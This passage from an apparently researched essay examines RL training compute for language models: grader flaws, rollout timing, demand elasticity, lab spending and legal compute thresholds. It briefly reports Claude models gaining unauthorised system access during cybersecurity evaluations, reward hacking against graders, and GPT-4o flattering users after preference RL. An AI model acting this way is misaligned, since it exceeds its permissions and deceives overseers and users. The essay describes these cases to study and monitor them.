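|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 31% | 30% |
| 250 | 24% | 47% | 23% |
| 500 | 91% | 94% | 3% |

After 250 updates, the extra compute has already made the model worse, and another 250 almost destroy its ability to do the task, even though the pass rate would make training look very successful.

Longer runs are also more likely to expose rare flaws in the grader. If one rollout in 100,000 exploits a flaw, a run of 12,800 rollouts has about a 12% chance of including at least one that does. A run of 5.3 million, like R1-Zero's, would include about 53. A grader that works in a small trial may therefore fail in a large run.

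Such problems can interrupt some RL training. In 2026, Anthropic paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks on models it had not yet released, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Although these incidents happened in evaluations, Kaplan has since said that flawed RL environments contributed to some recent incidents.

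During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier to monitor these environments and adjusted it so that models would have no incentive to evade it. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for human review, which cheaper chips would have done little to speed up.

Anthropic reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 with better environments, clearer rewards and closer monitoring, and Barber and Denain report that models had generally improved in the past year. Their interviewees still named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task, and one said that achieving it took many rounds of testing.

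### Grading work without an exact answer

No simple program can decide whether a legal memo is good. A developer can instead have a language model score each rollout against a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain. Patel and AJ say that OpenAI used such graders to train its models to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers, OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write the rubrics.

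This greatly widens the range of work that RL can cover, though someone still has to decide what counts as good. Paper Instruments argues that the reward for open-ended work has to be designed separately for each task, and its model's gains suggest this is practical in several professions. A poorly designed reward can do harm. Patel and AJ attribute GPT-4o's habit of flattering users partly to RL on user preferences.

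Model-based graders also use a lot of compute. Reading a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, compared with 8 to generate it and train on it. A grader the same size as the model that reads each rollout once adds about 25% to RL compute. If it reads the rollout separately for each of four criteria, it adds 100%. Grading only the finished document would use much less compute, but the grader could miss cheating during the rollout. Lambert lists graders among the reasons why leading developers' RL uses more compute than small experiments suggest. He also cites an OpenAI estimate that monitoring models' reasoning adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored.

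A developer can spend more compute to make these graders more accurate. If a grader is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote of nine gradings is right about 98% of the time. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If all nine choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, voting won't help. A better model may detect the error, and Patel and AJ expect progress in RL to produce better graders. Those graders could keep the process going until the work becomes too hard for the best available one to judge.

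### Why extra chips may not save time

Without asynchronous training, the developer has to finish one update before starting the next batch of rollouts. If each rollout takes a day, the developer can make about 90 updates in three months. With a thousand times as many chips, it could run a thousand times as many rollouts each day, but it would still make only about 90 updates.

Rollouts are already long. Lambert shows Microsoft AI's figures for a million rollouts from one day of a production run. If every rollout took the median time for its type of task and updates took no time at all, 90 days would allow:

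| Type of task | Rollout time | Updates in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and science | 7 minutes | 18,500 |
| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 3,800 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 1,400 |
| Invented day-long task | 1 day | 90 |
| Invented week-long task | 1 week | 12 |

R1-Zero's 10,400 updates took about eight days. At one update a day, the same number would take more than 28 years. Far fewer updates can still be useful. Microsoft used about 90 to turn Phi-4-reasoning into a stronger version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, but it had first trained the model on another model's reasoning. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that developers would want around 100 RL steps. If each task lasted a month, 100 steps would take more than eight years.

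Extra chips have some value because they allow larger batches, which make each update more reliable and can raise the performance ceiling, but the benefit shrinks as batches grow.

Faster chips help more directly. Suppose the model spends 16 hours of a day-long rollout writing and 8 hours waiting for its tools. If faster chips double its writing speed, the rollout takes 16 hours and 90 days allow 135 updates. Even infinitely fast chips would allow only 270 updates unless the tools also became faster. Patel and AJ note that experiments in biology, chipmaking and materials science have their own speed limits. A simulation can avoid some of the wait if it is accurate enough to replace the experiment.

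### Overlapping and restarting long attempts

If rollouts take a day, a developer could start a new batch every hour and update the model each time a batch finishes. After the first day, it would make 24 updates a day, or about 2,100 in three months. Each rollout would come from a version of the model 24 updates old, so the developer would have to correct for the difference between that version and the current one.

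Generating and training at the same time now looks feasible. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, made the generating and training software calculate identical probabilities from identical weights. That left only the difference between old and new weights, which they corrected by adjusting each token's influence according to how its probability had changed. Training remained stable for 20,000 updates, and the method also worked with a lag of 64 updates on tasks using tools. It completed training steps 2.40 times as fast as the version that alternated between generating and training.

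Overlap doesn't shorten the wait for feedback, however. If the model learns a new approach on Monday morning and uses it in a day-long rollout, the developer won't know whether it worked until Tuesday. Three months still allow only about 90 rounds of trying something, seeing the result and trying again. Switching to newer weights partway through a rollout lets the model use recent lessons sooner, but the grade still arrives at the end.

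Another way to save time is to avoid starting each attempt from the beginning. *SPROUT* (2026) saves the state of a software task after each turn, so that the model can return to an earlier point and try something else. If a day-long attempt went wrong in the last four hours, redoing only that part would take four hours instead of the 24 needed to start over.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) tested a related method, in which copies of the environment let the model try alternative continuations. After 8,704 full attempts, the model solved 37.2% of problems on a software benchmark, compared with 36.4% after 24,000 attempts with ordinary RL. The 8,704 attempts don't include the alternative continuations, which used 133 of the method's 321 GPU-hours in the full run, so the lower count doesn't represent a saving in compute. But when each ran for 40 hours on eight H100s, the method reached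 41.7% and ordinary RL reached 36.7%.

This turns extra compute into faster learning, as long as the developer can copy the environment. Developers can easily copy a code repository, but they can't rewind a laboratory experiment or a conversation with a customer. The approach also saves little time if the model makes its mistake in the first hour and the consequences appear only at the end.

### Bottlenecks and headroom

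Barber and Denain consider the supply of good tasks a key bottleneck. A commenter in another Redwood Research discussion doubted that RL would stop improving models altogether but thought a slowdown "very possible". The commenter expected developers to concentrate on economically attractive work with quick feedback, such as software engineering, and models to become much stronger there than elsewhere as a result.

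Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed three researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, under the headline "We're nowhere near the ceiling." One of them, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, thought it possible but unlikely that models would master everything people put into an RL environment and still struggle in the real world. His reason was that RL already produces skills that carry over to new situations. If skills also carry over from short tasks to long ones, developers won't need month-long rollouts to train models for month-long work.

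Recent results support some of this optimism. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes further RL on Kimi K3, a large open model already trained extensively with RL for coding. The model's scores rose by 4.5 to 5.8 points on four coding benchmarks. Although INTELLECT-2 had gained little from a similar starting point a year earlier, this result shows that heavy RL doesn't necessarily exhaust what a model can learn. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports long, log-linear improvement from its own RL recipe, although each further gain of that kind takes more training than the last.

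Developers are also preparing for larger runs. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes RL software for a cluster of 10,000 accelerators. According to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Develops Rocket AI Framework To Train Advanced Models Independently*, Microsoft's system supports runs lasting weeks or months on thousands of GPUs. These companies evidently expect to have enough tasks to keep the chips busy. Their best evidence comes from coding, where tasks are plentiful, tests can do much of the grading and most rollouts finish within hours. This is weak evidence about RL for work whose results take weeks to appear.

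## Whether RL keeps demand for training compute elastic

Much of the growth in RL compute up to 2026 was catch-up from a very low base, which could have happened even if chip prices had never changed. Whether cheaper chips will lead a developer to spend more or less on training depends on how a model's value grows as the developer adds compute, and either outcome is possible under plausible assumptions.

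### The arithmetic of catching up

If pretraining compute stays the same and RL compute grows a hundredfold, from 1% of pretraining compute to an equal amount, the total compute for the run only about doubles, from 1.01 to 2 times the pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that rate compute doubles every six months, so the increase in RL compute would add no more than half a year of ordinary growth.

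| RL share, in FLOP | Whole run (pretraining = 1) | Equivalent growth since 1%, at fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | None |
| 10% | 1.1 | Under 1 month |
| 100% | 2 | 6 months |
| 900% | 10 | 20 months |
| 9,900% | 100 | 40 months |

Early increases in RL added very little to total training compute. If the tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 took OpenAI's total from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining, as Ord supposes, it added about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and the one after that by about nine.

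The catch-up is larger in chip time. If a FLOP of RL takes two and a half times as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining, as in the earlier example, the run's GPU-hours grow 3.4-fold as RL goes from a 1% share to parity with pretraining. That is closer to eleven months of ordinary growth.

Total training compute also grows faster temporarily while RL compute catches up with pretraining compute. If pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and RL compute rises from 1% of pretraining compute to parity over two years, the total grows about 5.6-fold a year during that period, then returns to fourfold growth. A forecast that extended the faster rate would greatly overestimate later training compute.

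A developer that uses nine units of compute on RL for every unit on pretraining needs ten times as much compute as for pretraining alone, and five times as much as if RL and pretraining used equal amounts. It will buy that much only if the extra RL is worth the money.

### A simple model of demand

The following model is an invented illustration, not a published result. A developer buys compute for a training stage until the next GPU-hour adds only as much value as it costs. The elasticity measures how strongly the developer's purchases respond to price. Halving the price multiplies the number of GPU-hours bought by 2 to the power of the elasticity. When the price falls, spending rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

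Everything depends on how value grows with compute, C. Let p be the price of a GPU-hour.

If value grows as a power of compute, with a between 0 and 1:

value = k × C^a

The next GPU-hour adds a × k × C^(a − 1). Setting this equal to p gives C = (a × k / p)^(1 / (1 − a)), so the elasticity is 1 / (1 − a), which is always above 1.

If value grows with the logarithm of compute:

value = k × ln(C)

The next GPU-hour adds k / C. Setting this equal to p gives p × C = k. Spending is the same at every price, so the elasticity is exactly 1.

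If value approaches a ceiling, A:

value = A − D / C^B

The next GPU-hour adds B × D / C^(B + 1). Setting this equal to p gives C = (B × D / p)^(1 / (1 + B)), so the elasticity is 1 / (1 + B), which is always below 1.

| How value grows | Elasticity | Purchases when the price halves | Spending when the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, a = 0.5 | 2 | 4 times | Doubles |
| Power, a = 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.16 times | Rises 8% |
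| Logarithm | 1 | 2 times | Unchanged |
| Ceiling, B = 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.59 times | Falls 21% |
| Ceiling, B = 1.7 | 0.37 | 1.29 times | Falls 35% |

In all three cases, the size of the gains affects how much compute the developer buys but not how strongly its purchases respond to price, which depends on the shape of the curve. In the logarithmic case, halving k halves the budget and leaves the elasticity at 1. Ord's comparison of slopes is therefore limited evidence about elasticity. If a tenfold increase in RL compute adds a third as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, a developer should spend less on RL than on pretraining, but its demand for RL compute may respond to price just as strongly.

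A second training stage always adds to demand, because the developer buys compute for RL on top of what it buys for pretraining. Whether it also makes demand more responsive to price depends on how the two stages compare. Suppose a developer buys 100 million GPU-hours for each stage at $2 per GPU-hour, the value of pretraining is logarithmic in compute, and the price then falls to $1.

| | GPU-hours at $2 | GPU-hours at $1 | Change in spending |
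|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 100 million | 200 million | $200 million to $200 million |
| With RL as a power, a = 0.5 | 200 million | 600 million | $400 million to $600 million |
| With RL as a logarithm | 200 million | 400 million | $400 million to $400 million |
| With RL near a ceiling, B = 1.7 | 200 million | 329 million | $400 million to $329 million |

In the last row, RL doubles the developer's initial spending and makes that spending fall when chips get cheaper. RL makes total demand more responsive to chip prices only if its returns diminish more slowly than those of pretraining.

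The table treats the stages as independent. If they are complements, cheaper compute raises demand for compute more, because each stage makes the other more productive. For example, if value is proportional to (pretraining compute)^0.3 × (RL compute)^0.3, the elasticity is 1 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5, compared with 1.43 for a single stage with an exponent of 0.3. The chess experiments fit this relationship fairly well, since RL multiplied the pass rates of weaker and stronger pretrained models by about the same factor.

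### Applying the model to the S-curve

The S-curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to RL pass rates approaches a ceiling, and far beyond its midpoint it matches the third case. If a model's value is proportional to its pass rate, the elasticity at any point on the curve is:

elasticity = 1 / (1 + B × (2s − 1))

Here s is the share of the possible gain that the model has already made. These are the results for a B of 1.7, the value for the longest run:

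| Share of possible gain | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| 41% | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.42 |
| 98% | 0.38 |

The table starts at 41% because a smaller run would never pay for itself. Gains come slowly at the bottom of the curve, so a developer buys nothing until the price is low enough to justify a run that reaches 41%. Above that point, demand is elastic only up to the midpoint. When the price halves, a developer at the midpoint buys 67% more compute and spends 17% less. At 98%, where the longest run ended, the developer buys about 30% more and spends 35% less.

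So a developer that trained one model on one fixed set of problems would soon respond to cheaper chips by spending less. Leading developers don't train models that way, and a model's value doesn't necessarily follow its test scores.

One reason is that customers may value the last few percentage points of success rate much more than the first few. An agent that succeeds at 98% of its steps finishes a 50-step job 36% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% finishes it 61% of the time.

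A model's value may also grow by a percentage with each improvement, instead of by a fixed amount. From o1 to o3, training compute increased tenfold and the score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 4.4 points. If that increase in compute was all RL, and each point raised a model's value by 5%, ten times the RL compute would raise the value by 24%. Value would then follow a power law in RL compute with an exponent of 0.09, giving an elasticity of 1.10. If each point raised the value by 20%, the elasticity would be 1.53. The same log-linear gains in capability can therefore lead to level or rising spending, depending on how much customers will pay for the improvement. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much they will pay.

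Cheaper compute also makes new kinds of training worthwhile. Suppose RL in any one subject takes a million GPU-hours and extra hours are useless. At $2 an hour, 40 subjects are each worth more than the $2 million they cost. At $1 an hour, 100 subjects are each worth more than the $1 million they cost. The developer then buys 100 million hours instead of 40 million and spends $100 million instead of $80 million, without buying more hours for any of the original 40 subjects. This is probably the best argument that RL makes demand elastic, since developers have been spreading RL from mathematics and code to other work.

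The cost of tasks limits this, however. When the price of compute halves, the developer has to double the number of tasks to keep its compute spending level. But in the earlier example of a $1,000 task, the combined cost of the task and its compute falls by only 35%. With a $10,000 task it falls by about 10%, and the developer seems unlikely to double the number of tasks in response. Expensive tasks could therefore add a lot to the demand for compute while making that demand less sensitive to price.

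### What developers spend

By You's estimate, Anthropic's actual spending on compute and infrastructure was $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

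Only part of this pays for training, and only a small part of that pays for the final run that produces a released model. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* uses projections under which Anthropic would spend $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of total costs of about $9.7 billion. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research and development compute went to final runs:

| Company | Research and development compute | Share used for final runs |
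|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model. Without its video models, the share would be about 12%, similar to the other two. The figures also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments usually keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs may account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

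If final runs take a tenth of a developer's research compute and RL doubles the compute they use, total research compute grows by only about a tenth, unless the developer also runs many more RL experiments. RL in final runs therefore can't explain a fourfold annual increase in spending.

The price of renting a chip rose in 2026. According to Dwarkesh's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, spot prices, which customers pay for chips at short notice, had risen by more than 40% from their low in February. Google was reportedly paying SpaceX about twice the spot price for 110,000 GPUs, because large developers also need security and scale. These increases conflict with the popular explanation that cheaper compute causes the growth in its use. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), for example, describes compute costs as plummeting while usage grows even faster, and calls the result a "Classic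 Jevons Paradox".

Anthropic's accounts show the same thing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company blamed its operating loss mainly on short-term compute, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals. The Chinese news outlet 钛媒体, in *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, reports that short-term commitments made up $5 billion of the quarter's $9.9 billion bill. Compute was 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. Those percentages imply that the bill rose by nearly 80% in three months, and the average price of a GPU-hour almost certainly rose too.

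Spending that rises along with the price is the opposite of the Jevons pattern. But whether compute got cheaper or more expensive in 2026 depends on the unit, and Axios could still be right about the price of useful work rather than the price of a GPU-hour. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An hour on newer chips therefore buys more agent work than their arithmetic speed alone would suggest, and better algorithms lower the cost further.

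The main problem, whichever unit is chosen, is that demand grew for reasons unrelated to price. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled over the year to August, to more than $40 billion. Dwarkesh argues that better models make each chip worth more. If an H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year at current wages, or 15 times the spot price. One reader replied that this reasoning applies only to work done entirely inside a computer. For such work, the argument explains how developers can want more chips at a higher price.

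Such data can't reveal the elasticity. Suppose the price of a GPU-hour rises from $2 to $2.80 while a developer's purchases double from 100 million hours to 200 million. If the elasticity is 0.5, demand at the old price must have grown to 237 million hours before the higher price reduced it to 200 million. If the elasticity is 2, demand must have grown to 392 million. Both elasticities fit the figures, but when the price next falls, other things equal, spending would fall if the elasticity is 0.5 and rise if it is 2.

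Limited supply and outside funding also make the elasticity of demand harder to measure. Dwarkesh estimates that the supply of compute grows about threefold a year, from better chips (1.4 times), new factories (1.2 times) and AI's growing share of advanced chip production (1.8 times). The last of these will soon reach its limit. When supply can't grow faster to meet demand, extra demand mostly raises the price. One developer can still expand by outbidding others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. And if investors give a developer a fixed sum for compute and the developer spends it all, the elasticity will appear to be exactly 1 whatever the returns to training.

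A better test needs a price change unrelated to demand, such as a new supply deal that makes chips cheaper for one developer but not its rivals. Anthropic expects its own data centres to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity, which might provide such a test. But the company has already committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, so its bills will partly reflect those commitments for years.

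### Cheap compute and experiments

A developer that saves money on training can spend it on research. Experiments test new algorithms, RL recipes and sets of tasks, and some of the largest experiments produce models that customers never see. The charts that 机器之心 reproduced from Kaplan's article include three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

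Experiments may respond to price more strongly than final runs do. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If the value of research is proportional to this progress and labour stays fixed, the demand model gives an elasticity of 1 / (1 − 0.45), or about 1.8. Halving the price of compute would then raise spending on experiments by about 76%. The exponents are assumptions, and twice as much progress may not be worth twice as much money, so 1.8 is at best a rough estimate.

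The formula also implies that doubling research labour, whether human or AI, doubles the amount of compute the developer wants at a given price. Extra labour makes compute more valuable because researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli uses this to reinterpret an estimate by METR that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. When Tadepalli separates out the extra compute Anthropic would have bought to keep up with its more productive researchers, AI's own share falls below half.

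This rise in demand, too, could look like a response to price. It could outlast the RL catch-up, because it continues as long as AI keeps making researchers more productive.

Some research needs little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Among those that used significant resources, this compute doubled each year, while the compute used in training runs grew fourfold. Barnett also concluded that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow innovation dramatically. A developer with cheap chips may therefore run many more experiments without getting a proportional increase in useful ideas.

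Experiments compete only partly with final runs. A successful experiment can raise the best performance an RL recipe can reach, which makes a longer run worthwhile again. But it can also let developers produce the same model with less compute, and IT之家 reports that McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms rather than more compute. When experiments reduce the compute needed, research spending rises while the final run stays small, which is consistent with the disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

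### Cheap compute and inference

Inference is the other main competing use of compute. Dwarkesh cites Epoch AI's estimate that about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending went to inference in 2024, and he guesses that the share has since reached at least half. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May 2026 finding that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. With customers waiting, a developer gives up some revenue for every chip it uses for training.

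Ord thinks RL itself shifts spending from training to inference, because it makes models reason for longer and the developer pays for that reasoning every time somebody uses the model. He expected the gains that RL offers for little compute to run out soon, leaving longer reasoning as the main way to turn compute into better results. Demand for compute would then keep growing, but a shrinking share of it would be for training.

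His own figures suggest an opposing effect. He estimates that ten times as much RL lets a model get the same results with about a third of the tokens. Whether the extra RL saves the developer money depends on how much it would otherwise spend serving the model's users.

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Extra training cost, relative to pretraining | Inference bill at which the extra RL pays for itself |
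|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 0.09 times | 0.14 times the cost of pretraining |
| 100% to 1,000% | 9 times | 13.5 times the cost of pretraining |
| 1,000% to 10,000% | 90 times | 135 times the cost of pretraining |

The first step recovers its cost with very little use. The second needs much more use, but a popular model may get enough. Pretraining with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP costs roughly $90 million on H100s running at 30% of top speed and $2 per GPU-hour. If RL costs the same as pretraining, ten times as much RL adds about $830 million. The developer recovers that once the model has done work that would have cost $1.25 billion in inference without the extra RL. Anthropic's total compute bill is about eight times that amount every quarter. Some of its models could plausibly exceed $1.25 billion, though Anthropic doesn't publish inference costs by model.

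The calculation assumes that the developer has enough good tasks and that Ord's ratio, which comes mainly from competition mathematics, holds for ordinary use and for much larger RL runs. Even so, it weakens Ord's conclusion that cheap RL is nearly finished, because whether a developer can afford more RL depends on how many users it has as well as on the cost of training. Saving tokens is worth more when a model is used more, so heavy use can raise the demand for RL even though inference and RL compete for chips.

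How far inference can replace training also depends on whether a model keeps improving when it gets more inference compute per task than it used in training, or stops improving at that amount. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, James Tillman (2026) calls the ability to keep improving "compute extrapolation". A model trained with at most 100,000 tokens per attempt lacks this ability if it does no better with a million. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 lacked it, and that developers began to overcome the limit only in the year before he wrote, perhaps only in some subjects.

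Tillman sets the boundary at the amount of compute per task that covers 99% of training compute, so that a single unusually long task has little effect. He then measures how far past the boundary the model keeps improving, and how steeply. Suppose a model scores 50% at the boundary, and its earlier trend would take it to 70% with ten times as much compute. If it reaches 60%, half the expected gain, its slope is 0.5.

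Without compute extrapolation, a developer that wants to sell week-long reasoning has to train with rollouts nearly that long, so training compute grows with inference compute and each extension makes RL more expensive. With extrapolation, the developer can train on shorter tasks and use more inference compute for longer ones, which removes one important reason for larger RL runs. The developer may still want more RL, because each improvement carries over to a wider range of tasks. Tillman expects extrapolation to come more easily in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise partial progress. Developers have also found RL easiest to use in those areas.

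### Rules that count training compute

Some laws require closer oversight of models whose training compute exceeds a threshold. These thresholds are set in FLOP rather than dollars, so cheaper compute moves models towards them even when demand is inelastic. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the price of compute then halves, its next run uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the logarithmic case and crosses a 10²⁶ threshold. Near a ceiling with a B of 1.7, the next run uses only 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

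Whether the total includes RL makes as much difference as the price. If RL used as much compute as the rest of training, leaving it out would halve the total. If it used nine times as much, leaving it out would omit 90% of the compute.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total explicitly includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer.

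The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. Article 51 refers to the cumulative amount of computation used for training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubted that this wording would capture the source of reasoning models' abilities unless regulators stretched it quite far. That seems too pessimistic for RL, because Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory text, covers activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. RL plainly fits that description, although the recital doesn't name it.

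Caputo's doubt applies better to inference compute, which neither threshold counts once a model is in use. If Ord is right that most future gains will come from longer reasoning, models could become much more capable in practice with no change in their total training compute. Compute extrapolation would widen this gap between capability and training compute.

SB 53 and Article 51 also don't specify how to count compute spent on discarded rollouts or on models that serve as graders. Suppose a developer uses 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and the same for RL, or 9 × 10²⁵ in total. A grader as large as the model, reading every rollout once, would add a quarter to the RL compute and bring the total to just over 10²⁶ FLOP. Whether the model exceeds California's threshold would then depend on whether the developer counts the grader's compute.

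Kaplan criticised OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss for ignoring progress from RL. A training-compute threshold avoids that weakness, but the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. In backslashN's thread, Nesov supposed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that later improvements to pretraining made compute about three times as effective. An equally capable model would then need only about 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN worried that this fall in compute requirements undermines proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Nesov replied that whether it does depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require.

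Anthropic now favours a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers for much the same reason. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the company had supported 10²⁶ in SB 53 as a starting point but has since concluded that compute tracks capabilities less closely than people expected. A threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some highly capable models, and he said relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much.

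McCandlish also said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and so has more capable models below 10²⁶. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although it would also cover rivals' smaller models.

Even a threshold of 10²⁵ covers one model at a time and leaves out most experiments. McCandlish wants rules to also account for a model's actual capabilities and how fast AI accelerates research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers also report how they allocate their compute, with independent evaluators checking key figures. Wheatley (2026) notes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company considers compute one of the easiest inputs to verify.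 If several developers regularly published these figures and the prices they paid, outsiders could begin to separate growth in RL compute from growth in other uses of compute.
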